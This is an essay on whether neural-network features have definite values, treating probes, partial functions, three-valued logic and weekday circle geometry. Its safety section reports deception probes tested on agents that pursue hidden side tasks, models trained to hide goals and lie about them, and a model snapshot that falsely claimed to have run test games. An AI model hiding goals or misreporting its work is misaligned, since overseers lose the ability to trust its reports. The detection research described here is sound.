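# Do the internal features of neural networks always have definite values?

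## What it means for a network to hold a value for a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers in the field often report their findings as if they were measurements, by giving a value to something the network represents. They might say that a language model has a running total of 12, or that it represents the statement "Paris is the capital of France" as true. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and anyone with access to the model can inspect all of them. Whether the network also has a value for a feature, such as the running total, depends on what it takes for a network to hold one.

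The claim about Paris concerns something between the truth of the statement and the model's output. The statement's truth is a fact about France and would hold even if the model had never processed the sentence. The output is what the model answers when someone asks, which may be "yes". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that the claim is correct if the model has a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to output. They judge a candidate tag by four criteria, all of which come in degrees: accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherence (the tags respect logic and survive rephrasing), uniformity (one decoding rule works for both cities and arithmetic), and use in working out the output.

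Accuracy alone cannot show that a network tags statements as true, because on any set of uncontroversial test statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by scientists". A tag for either of those would score just as well. This is a version of an older problem in philosophy. Suppose an activation that normally accompanies dogs also appears when the system sees a horse in bad light. Does it then represent a dog, a horse, or a dog under poor conditions? *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours the view that what a state represents depends on what the system is set up to do with it, and only partly on what produces it.

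### Activation vectors, features and readouts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and both add their results to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

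h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the set of vectors after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms.

The model produces one activation vector for each layer and token position. A ten-token sentence in a model with 40 layers and d = 4,096 yields 400 vectors, or about 1.6 million numbers. The computational state is the whole set of activations at a given stage of processing a given input. The term is neutral about what, if anything, those numbers represent. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, reserves the phrase "internal state" for the same purpose.

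A feature is a property or variable that researchers take a network to represent in its activations, such as sentiment or a running sum, but usage varies widely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits among the things called features. Barez and colleagues use the term for the encoding, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects it. They add that such a structure may be one of several encodings of the same concept. For instance, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests need not be the model's only encoding of refusal.

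Features also differ in the kind of content they have. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) credits the philosopher David Chalmers with observing that generic talk of features obscures whether a network represents an object, a property or a proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers contrasts decoding *cat* with decoding *the cat sat on the mat*. Only the proposition can be true or false, and the claim about Paris needs content of that kind.

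A readout is any rule that turns an activation vector into a claimed value for a feature. Researchers obtain one kind, a probe, by training a classifier on activations with labels attached, for example activations from statements that people have marked true or false. The commonest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in a vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

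score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The basic probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes one vector x per token from a layer near the middle of the model, averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold τ.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained without labels, that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat the coefficient on each direction as the degree to which the corresponding feature is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the method and examines how well it extracts features.

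### Total and partial functions

A total function assigns a value to every input in its domain, as squaring does for numbers, while a partial function leaves some inputs without one. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0, and "the direct object of the sentence" has no value for "Anna slept".

Common definitions make a feature a total function, one with a value for every input, usually without comment. Kaarel Hänni, in a LessWrong post about searching for concepts inside models, treats each feature as a function from the model's input space to some output space, and a simple map computes its value from the activations. Hänni admits that this does not settle what features are. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), on how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, defines a feature's activation as a number measuring how strongly a pattern is present in an input. Assigning a value to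 every input causes little trouble for that kind of feature, since an absent pattern is present to degree zero. It is harder to accept for a feature such as the direct object of a sentence. "Anna slept" has no direct object, and the number that a readout gives for it does not measure the degree of anything.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, give the most careful definition of what it takes for activations to carry a value, and their version has room for gaps. It starts outside the network. Let W be the world and α the process that turns the world into input data X. The network maps X to an output Y, and the definition cuts it in two at some internal stage: f₁ takes the input to the activations Z, and f₂ takes the activations to the output. M is the set of values of interest. One function, φ, goes from the world to M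 and gives the value that ought to be there. Another, g, goes from the activations to M and is the readout. The activations contain a world model if, at least to a good approximation,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Observing the world, running the network and reading the result must give the same value as looking at the world directly. The worked example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. W contains the reviewers and their emotions, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, φ is a human labeller's judgment of the sentiment, and g picks out the activation of one neuron, which predicted sentiment very well.

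Without further limits, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because one could choose any g and then define φ to agree with it. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear maps for g and judgements that a person can understand for φ. A world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function computes the same value directly from the input, and as emergent only if none computes it from the output. It is causal if the value in M also predicts some aspect of the network's later behavior. The sentiment neuron met this last condition, because the network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

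A feature can lack a value in what Li and colleagues call local world models. A language model tuned on descriptions of actions in one small domain appeared to track the state of that domain, but there was no evidence that the same readout explained anything when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues therefore let the equation hold only for a subset W′ of world states, and speculate that this is the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The readout g still returns an output for every vector in Z, including vectors from inputs outside W′ and vectors that no input would produce. For example, the sentiment neuron has some activation while the network processes a bus timetable. But the equation no longer holds outside W′, so we lose the reason for calling that output a value of the feature.

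### The argument from definite activations

The case for thinking that every feature always has a value is short:

1. For a given run on a given input, every activation in the network is a definite number.
2. A readout is a function of activations, so it returns exactly one output for each state.
3. So every feature has a definite value in every state.

The first premise is true. Rounding can differ slightly between machines, but each run has its own definite numbers. The second is true by definition, at least for deterministic readouts. Together they show that every *readout* has a definite output in every state. Concluding that the feature has a definite value requires another premise, that the feature's value in a state is the same thing as the readout's output.

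A spreadsheet shows why this is a real addition. Suppose a column holds wedding dates, and a formula subtracts the year in each cell from the current year to give the length of each marriage. An unmarried person's cell is blank. Excel treats a blank as a date in 1900, so in 2026 the formula returns 126. The cell's content is definite, and the formula is a function that returns a single number, but that number isn't the length of a marriage, because the person isn't married.

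One could supply the missing premise by defining "the model represents the statement as true" to mean that a particular probe scores the statement above 0.5. Every feature would then have a value, but each probe would define a different feature. A second probe trained on another set of statements will have different weights. If the two probes are equally accurate on the test statements but score a new statement 0.9 and 0.2, each score is definite, but the model still has no determinate value for the truth of that statement, in the sense of a value that is the same for every acceptable readout. I doubt anyone who builds a lie detector wants this definition.

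The other way to supply it is with evidence that the readout tracks the feature in the state being read. High accuracy on a test set is evidence of this for states that resemble the test set. If a probe sorts statements about cities correctly 98% of the time, there is some reason to trust its score on the next statement about a city. That accuracy is no reason to trust its score on "What is the capital of France?", because the question has no correct label.

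A network's activations seem to determine all the facts about its features, including whether a feature has a value at all. If two runs of the same network have identical activations, it is hard to see how a feature could have one value in the first run and another in the second. This does not imply that every feature always has a value, because the activations can also determine that a feature has none. Similarly, a complete list of the pieces on a chessboard and their positions tells us where the white queen is or, if it has been captured, that it is not on the board.

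### Probe scores as evidence in safety work

Developers now act on readouts, and how much the gap in the argument matters depends on what they take a score to mean. Kramár and colleagues report that their results informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. One of their designs uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless below the lower threshold and as an attack above the upper one, and it passes anything in between to a language model for a verdict. This makes the probe a partial readout of sorts, but it gives no answer when its score is inconclusive, rather than when the question doesn't apply. The gap in the argument hardly matters for this job, because being an attack is a property of the prompt, and people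 can label prompts without any theory of what the model represents.

Deception is different because the label depends on the model. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent pursues a hidden side task, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) In another test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have the goal, so only that model was lying. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%, using information that was not in the text.

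To label such data, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to define belief. They count a model as believing a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the experimenters remove some pressure to deny it, or if the model had to absorb it to do well on its training data. None of these conditions holds for the statement that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, an example Herrmann and Levinstein use for another purpose, or for its negation, so the model has no belief either way. Belief on this definition is therefore partial, meaning that it is undefined for some statements. (It may also conflict with itself, since a document in the context that contradicts a well-known fact would seem to meet the first condition for a statement and the third for its negation.) The probe is a total function, which gives every set of activations a score from 0 to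 1, and it is trained to output 1 for knowing falsehoods and 0 for everything else. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that believes what it asserts from one that has no belief either way. That difference may not matter to someone watching for sabotage, but it should matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the assertion.

Some readouts return sentences instead of scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and produces an English explanation of it. In one session, an early snapshot of the model reported that its new game strategy had won decisively in test runs, though it had no tools for running code. The explanations for the tokens in that report included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic classifies this as a case where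 the model "internally knows" it made something up. The transcript confirms that no test runs took place, but not that the model held this as a value. The model may only have carried information from which a second model could work it out.

Checking such claims requires cases where the right value is known independently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they verified in the models' written reasoning. Probes that did well on prompted lies did much worse on these models, and the researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues have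 since reported highly effective probes in the same setting, so the evidence on how well detectors work in practice is changing quickly. However, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a single probe can suit every kind of deception.

Even a more accurate probe would not show that the network uses the feature the probe reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3–6% without it, and the truth probes' readings shifted towards "true" along with the answers. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect shrank by at most 13%. The readings were definite and moved with the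 answers, but the answers mostly did not depend on the directions that the probes read.

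## Undefined, zero, unknown and undecided values

A low score from a lie detector can reflect either a belief or the absence of one, and other readouts can give the same value in even more situations. For example, a results service might record how many goals a football team scored on Saturday in a field that accepts only whole numbers. If the entry is 0, the team may have played and failed to score, it may have had no match, nobody may have sent in the result, or the match may still be in progress. Each of these situations has a counterpart in a language model. In the table, the feature is the number of days from Monday to the meeting, which ranges from 0 to 6.

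| Case | Goals on Saturday | Input to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The team lost 2–0 | "The meeting is on Monday." |
| Inapplicable | The team had no match | "The kettle has boiled." |
| Unknown | Nobody has sent in the result | "The meeting is on the day we agreed." |
| Undecided | The match is still going on | "The meeting is on Monday or Wednesday." |

Suppose someone trains a probe to estimate this number, using only sentences that name a single day. It should output about 0 for "The meeting is on Monday." It will also output a number for each of the other three sentences, but its training gives no reason to trust those numbers. The kettle sentence might get 0.1, which looks like Monday. The last sentence might get 1, the average of 0 and 2, which looks like Tuesday.

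Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a readout, φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))), fails in a different way for each of these three sentences. When the text is about a kettle, φ has no value for g to match. When the text mentions "the day we agreed", φ has a value, but no readout can recover it. Two people could write that sentence about meetings on different days. The network would have the same activations for both because the text is the same, so g would return the same day and be wrong about at least one of the meetings. When the text offers Monday or Wednesday, the activations may well rule out the other five days, but g loses that information because it has to return a single number.

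An unknown day differs from an undecided one in what the network can do next, even though one could describe the unknown day as undecided among all seven. If a state encodes seven equally likely days, later layers can work out that the chance of a weekend meeting is two in seven. A state that encodes nothing about the meeting doesn't support that calculation.

The vector at one position can also lack information that is present elsewhere in the network's computational state. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" At layer 2, they could recover the day from the vector at the weekday's own token every time. At the position where the answer goes, they succeeded only 12.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing, and accuracy there did not pass 80% until layer 18.

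A value is *undefined* in a state if the feature doesn't apply or the network hasn't computed it. It is *uncommitted* if the feature applies but the state doesn't select one of several candidates. The day of the week is undefined for the kettle because the feature doesn't apply, and for "the day we agreed" because the network hasn't computed it. For "Monday or Wednesday", it is uncommitted.

### Failed presuppositions and a third truth value

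Philosophers have long argued about descriptions that apply to nothing, usually using the example "The present king of France is wise." Bertrand Russell held that this sentence is false because it claims, among other things, that France has a king. Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, objected that a speaker who uses the phrase "the king of France" implies that there is such a person but doesn't assert it. On his view, if there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false. On either view, it doesn't follow that the king is foolish. Similarly, a low score for "the meeting is on Wednesday" supports "the meeting is on some other day" only if there is a meeting.

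Strawson later narrowed the claim in *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964), accepting that a missing referent leaves only some sentences without a truth value. If there is no local swimming pool, "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" still seems plainly false, because the sentence is about Jones. Researchers can likewise replace an undefined value with an ordinary zero by asking whether something is present, although this changes the question. "Which day is the meeting?" has no answer for a text about a kettle, but the answer to "Does the text mention a Wednesday meeting?" is no.

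Three-valued logics add a value for sentences that are neither true nor false. Jan Łukasiewicz wanted it for statements about an open future, and Stephen Kleene for computations that may never return a result. Kleene's strong rules make a compound sentence true or false whenever its defined parts determine the answer, so "true or undefined" is true and "false and undefined" is false. This suits unknown values, because the compound has the same value whatever the missing value is. Under his weak rules, one undefined part makes the whole sentence undefined, which suits inapplicable values. If there is no meeting, for example, "two days after the meeting" does not refer to a day.

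Neither set of rules handles undecided values well. After reading "The meeting is on Monday or Wednesday", we can't call either "it is on Monday" or "it is on Wednesday" true or false, so both get the third value. The compound "it is on Monday or it is on Wednesday" also gets the third value, even though we have just read that it is true. No table can fix this, because a table sets a compound's value using only the values of its parts. "It is on Monday or it is raining in Lima" also joins two parts with the third value, so it would get the same result, but nothing in the text makes it true.

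The same difficulty arises in quantum mechanics, where some properties of a particle seem to have no precise value. Calosi and Toader (2025), in *Bivalent Quantum Indeterminacy*, argue that two truth values are enough to describe such cases. If a particle has a definite spin along one axis, they count "its spin along another axis is up" and "its spin along that axis is down" as false, but "its spin along that axis is up or down" as true. They give up the rule that the truth of an "or" sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. Networks aren't quantum systems, but they can be described in the same way, so that "the state encodes Monday" and "the state encodes Wednesday" are both false while "the state encodes Monday-or-Wednesday" is true.

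### Gaps and gluts

Philosophers call color a *determinable*. Red and blue are *determinates* of color, and scarlet is a determinate of red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, the logician W. E. Johnson introduced these terms in 1921 and called it a universally adopted postulate that things are "in actual fact, absolutely determinate".

The philosopher Jessica Wilson rejected the postulate in 2013. Wilson holds that a thing is indeterminate in some respect if it has a determinable property but no unique determinate of that property at some level of detail. In a *gap*, the thing has no determinate. For example, present facts might guarantee that tomorrow's sea battle will have an outcome without fixing which one. A *glut* occurs when there is more than one determinate. Mount Everest has a boundary, but many slightly different masses of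 rock are equally good candidates to be the mountain, and each has its own precise edge.

Wilson's definition separates indeterminate values from inapplicable ones by requiring that the thing have the determinable. A sonata has no color, so it is not an example of indeterminate color. The definition also refers to levels, which helps describe cases where only the less specific value is determinate. If a text places the meeting "at the weekend", a network could have a determinate value for weekday-or-weekend and none for the day.

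In *Quantum metaphysical indeterminacy*, Calosi and Wilson (2018) argue that something can have a determinable, such as color, without having exactly one determinate at each level. Their example is an iridescent feather that is red from one perspective and blue from another because of the interference of light, not because its parts differ in color. The feather has a color, they argue, but it would be arbitrary to call either shade *the* color. A critic could reply that the feather does have one precise property, that of being red from here and blue from there. This is true, but that property isn't a shade. Likewise, a network's activations are as precise as Johnson requires, but a complete description of them might still not single out a day.

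Some philosophers deny that physics supplies any examples. Glick (2021) suggests in *Quantum Mechanics Without Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy in some versions of quantum theory may be merely representational. This would not count against using Wilson's distinctions for networks, because a feature's value is itself a matter of representation.

Calosi and Wilson lean towards gluts for quantum superpositions, partly because a bare gap loses information. A state that mixes two outcomes 50:50 and one that mixes them 10:90 both lack a determinate value, yet they are different states. Calosi and Wilson suggest that a thing can have each of several determinates to some degree, such as 0.1 and 0.9. "The meeting is on Monday or Wednesday" and "The meeting is almost certainly on Wednesday, but possibly on Monday" differ in the same way as the two states, and a readout that returned "undecided" for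 both would not distinguish them.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow for gaps in their definition of a feature. A feature is a function from *some* of the possible inputs to vectors of one or more dimensions. Their example assigns each integer token its value and is active on integer tokens only. But they also want to write an activation vector as a sum over features,

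x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t),

where t is the input and Vᵢ places feature i in activation space. For the sum to make sense, every feature has to contribute something, so they set fᵢ(t) to zero when t is outside the feature's domain. With the integer feature, this removes the difference between zero and inapplicable. The token "7" adds seven times some direction to the sum, while "0" adds nothing and "cat" adds nothing.

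A circle doesn't have this problem. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped similar dictionary directions. Some groups spanned planes in which the days of the week, or the months, lay in order around a circle. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is". They moved the point for Monday to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the Monday token's activations with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

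In an idealized version, the day k days after Monday sits at the point (cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7)), so the days are 51.4° apart and all at distance 1 from the center. To read off a day, we find the point's angle and choose the day with the nearest angle. For example, a point at distance 1 and 102.9° reads as Wednesday. Monday's angle is zero, but its point is (1, 0), so the center is still free for texts with no day in them.

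In practice, such texts won't land exactly on the center, because other features leave small residues in the plane. A residue of (0.01, 0.02) has an angle of 63.4°, which reads as Tuesday. Shifting it by 0.04 to (0.01, −0.02) changes the angle to 296.6°, which reads as Sunday, two days earlier. The same shift would turn the Wednesday point by at most 2.3°, so the angle is only informative if the point is far enough from the center.

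Undecided values cause problems farther from the center. If a network stored "Monday or Wednesday" as the average of the two points, the result would lie at 51.4° and distance 0.62, in the same direction as Tuesday. The average of all seven days is the center, so "any day" would be stored at the same point as "no day".

Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to average in this way. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favored one day. When it favored neither, the points were 21–27% closer to the center than when it fully favored one, but they still lay in the direction of one of the two days. For neighboring days, the two groups of points were too close to separate cleanly. A readout that used only the angle would return a single day for a sentence that leaves two open. In Wilson's terms, this looks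 like neither a clean gap nor an even glut, at least in this plane, though some trace of the second day may remain elsewhere in the vector.

### Points between the days

Researchers have since found other curved features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that star positions lie on a sphere. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the circle of months to the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. The circle persists even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months together.

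It is natural to assume that every point on a smooth curve is a value. If Monday is at 0° and Tuesday at 51.4°, then 25.7° might mean midnight between them. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very early on" moved a day's point towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such a curve match distances between the model's outputs.

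Neighboring days were 44–60° apart in the model Gupta and colleagues studied. They found that explicit clock times moved the point by at most 6.3°, and that phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. They then pushed the point up to halfway towards the next day, in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When the experimenters intervened near the output, moving around the circle changed behavior gradually, but at layer 2 the behavior hardly changed close to a day and changed quickly between days.

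So a point can be far from the center and still have no value if it lies between two days. This may be peculiar to weekdays, which take only seven discrete values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous features such as color for future work.

### Who sets the threshold

How far from the center is far enough? Part of the answer is arithmetic. A disturbance of size δ can turn a point at distance r by at most arcsin(δ/r), and a reading changes once the angle is off by more than half the gap between days, 25.7°. A point that starts in the direction of the right day is therefore safe if

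r > δ / sin 25.7° ≈ 2.3δ.

With residues of about 0.02, a distance of 0.05 would be enough. The scatter is much larger for real text. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that points for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius. By the formula, a safe point would have to be 1.5 radii from the center, well outside the circle.

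Most of that scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed the shift by substituting each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracting the average. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and the safe distance to about 0.5. But the correction needs a weekday to replace, so it can't be used on a text without one, which is the case the threshold is supposed to detect.

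A point may also be near the center because the text names no day, because the day is stored at another position, or because the day is undecided. At token positions after the weekday, the circle shrank to roughly a tenth of its size, even though the text had just named a day. Uncertainty about the day also shrank it in the flight prompts. A small distance from the center therefore doesn't distinguish these cases.

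Someone building a monitor can choose a threshold to suit its use, by labeling texts with and without days and deciding how many false detections to accept for each day missed. A claim about the network itself needs a threshold based on what later layers do, such as the distance below which changing the angle no longer affects the answer. Engels and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one needed, moving the point in Mistral 7B over a grid of 100 angles and distances from 0 to 2 and recording which day scored highest. But one of the days always scores highest, even at distance 0, where all the angles are the same point. Finding the threshold would also require measuring how much the scores for the seven days changed.

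The effect of the angle may well fade gradually, in which case any exact cutoff is partly a convention. Albert and Loewer proposed a similar cutoff in 1992 for one interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a state can come very close to having a definite value without having one. Their rule counts the value as definite if the state falls short by less than some small amount P. Calosi and Wilson (2021), in *Quantum indeterminacy and the double-slit experiment*, call the need for such a rule controversial and regard the rule as a pragmatic step that does not change the apparent indeterminacy. A cutoff on the circle is pragmatic in the same sense.

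### "No day" as an eighth value

We could avoid gaps by adding "no day" to the list, so that every text has one of eight values. Researchers do the equivalent when they add a null value to a causal model or a "neither" class to a truth probe. Russell's answer to Strawson favors this approach. According to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell thought that whether to call the sentence about the king "false" or "neither" was "purely a verbal question". This is correct as a point about notation, since any partial function becomes total if we add a symbol for the missing outputs.

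Adding two days rotates the circle by 102.9°, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. The rotation doesn't move the center, which represents the added value "no day", so two days after no day is still no day, as the weak three-valued rules require. A single extra value also merges cases that we may want to distinguish. For example, the database query language SQL has one marker, NULL, which people use both for a phone number they don't know and for the phone number of someone who has no phone.

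Researchers may list "no day" as a value that the network itself does not represent. Representing that no day was named is different from representing nothing about the day, just as a security guard's log entry of "no visitors" is different from a blank page. One test would be to take the activations from a text that names no day and insert them into a run on "Two days from Monday is". If the model then responded as though the prompt had named no day, and did so for activations from many different texts, that would be evidence that it represents the absence. If it named some arbitrary day instead, the inserted activations probably represented nothing about the day.

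## Probes that return an answer where none exists

A linear truth probe will score an order, a question, half a sentence or a list of random numbers. Its formula,

score = σ(w·x + b),

has a result for every vector x, since any list of d numbers has a weighted sum.

The vectors that score 0.5 form a flat boundary, and the signed distance of x from that boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖. This distance depends only on x's component along w. If d = 4,096, the score does not depend on the other 4,095 dimensions, including any that encode whether the sentence makes a claim. Suppose a two-dimensional state encodes truth in its first coordinate and whether the model has learned anything about the subject in its second. True statements lie near (2, 5) and false ones near (−2, 5), so a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 scores them about 0.88 and 0.12. A statement about a town the model has never come across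 might land at (6, 0). It would score 0.998, well above the true statements, although its second coordinate is unlike any in the probe's training data.

It is tempting to read 0.998 as near-certainty that the statement is true. At best it is a conditional probability. If the training set has equal numbers of true and false statements and the probe fits them perfectly, then

score = p(x | true) / (p(x | true) + p(x | false)),

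where p(x | true) is the density of true statements at x. Let the two densities be 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². The score is 0.999, even though both kinds of statement hardly ever produce a vector like x. The score is the chance that the statement is true *given that it is either true or false*, and it contains no evidence on whether that condition holds.

Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four criteria for a truth tag, had earlier cast doubt on such probes in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024). They tested two published methods and found that the probes failed on simple variations of the statements, such as negations. They also argued that the methods would probably fail even if models had beliefs, because many other properties coincide with truth on the training statements. A probe can therefore produce convincing scores that don't reflect any belief.

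### Statements about places that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how truth probes handle statements that a model has no basis for judging. They used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three datasets contain about 22,700 statements linking cities to countries, drugs to diseases, and words to synonyms or broader terms. Each dataset includes true statements, false ones and ones labeled "neither", such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the invented names with a program that learns which letters tend to follow which in real names, then checked them against reference lists and, for places, drugs and diseases, against Google.

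Let K be what a model has learned and P(φ | K) the support that K gives to a statement φ. Then φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, as false if the support for its negation, P(¬φ | K), reaches another, and as "neither" if both fall short. Because this definition depends on what the model has learned, "neither" would also cover a true statement about a real village that is missing from the training data.

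Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions from earlier work on truth probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so that P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K). For a statement about Staakess, both probabilities could be close to zero. The second is that human labels match what the model has learned. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model that never encountered Bissau has not learned whether the statement is true or false, so a probe has nothing to find. A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to separate the two classes. The third assumption is that the last token of a statement encodes whether the model treats it as true or false.

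Their simplest comparison is the mean-difference probe, which is based on the difference between the average vector for true statements and the average for false ones. To let it abstain, they added conformal prediction, a way of turning scores into sets of plausible labels:

1. Set aside n calibration statements with known labels. For each, compute how badly the label fits the probe's score s. The measure is exp(−y·s), where y is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false".
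2. Compute the same measure for a new statement, once for each label it might have.
3. For each label, count the calibration statements that fit at least as badly, add one, and divide by n + 1.
4. Keep every label for which the result is above 0.1.

Suppose there are 99 calibration statements. If 49 of them fit their labels at least as badly as the new statement fits "true", the result is 50/100 and "true" stays in the set. If only two fit their labels as badly as the new statement fits "false", the result is 3/100 and "false" is removed. As long as new statements resemble the calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as "neither" if the set is empty or contains both labels.

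This procedure doesn't help with vectors far from the boundary. When s is large and positive, exp(−s) is close to zero, so the vector fits "true" better than almost every calibration statement fits its own label, and the procedure is sure to keep "true". The imaginary town at (6, 0) would be labelled true. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to it either, because the calibration set for these probes contained only true and false statements. In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe gave most statements about invented cities a definite label of true or false.

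### Scoring a sentence before it is finished

The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until its last word. A model may well have a value for something related before then, such as which country name is likely to come next. The mean-difference probe nevertheless gave confident truth scores to earlier words in sentences of this kind. In one text that began with a false statement and ended with a question mark, the probe gave the statement's period a score of 0.39, which counts as "false", and the question mark a score of 0.95, which counts as "true".

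Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) to find the informative tokens itself. It treats a statement as a bag of token vectors. For a probe that detects truth, a bag from a true statement should contain at least one token with the signal, and all other bags should contain none. Training has three stages:

1. Fit a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts the widest possible margin between two groups. Each token from a statement that isn't true has to score −1 or less, with a penalty for exceptions. For a true statement with L tokens, only the average matters. If one token scored +1 and the rest −1, the average would be (2 − L)/L, so a statement with eight tokens has to reach −0.75.
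2. Score all the tokens from true statements. Relabel a token as positive if it is among the highest-scoring and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia."
3. Drop the bags and train an ordinary SVM on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The same procedure gives a probe for "false" and one for "neither". A softmax then converts the three scores z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k)/Σⱼ exp(z_j), and conformal prediction determines which labels to keep.

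In the examples that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show, sAwMIL returns no answer before the word that completes the statement. That is an improvement for monitoring running text. But the second stage of training rules out positive labels on earlier tokens, so the lack of an answer there is partly a result of how the probe was trained, and isn't independent evidence of where the model works out whether a statement is true.

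### Scores and steering effects

The table shows how well each method sorted test statements into the three classes, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. Each cell gives the lowest and highest values among the models. The probes in this table read only the last token.

| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.35 |
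| Mean-difference probe | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Three-class SVM | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| sAwMIL | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

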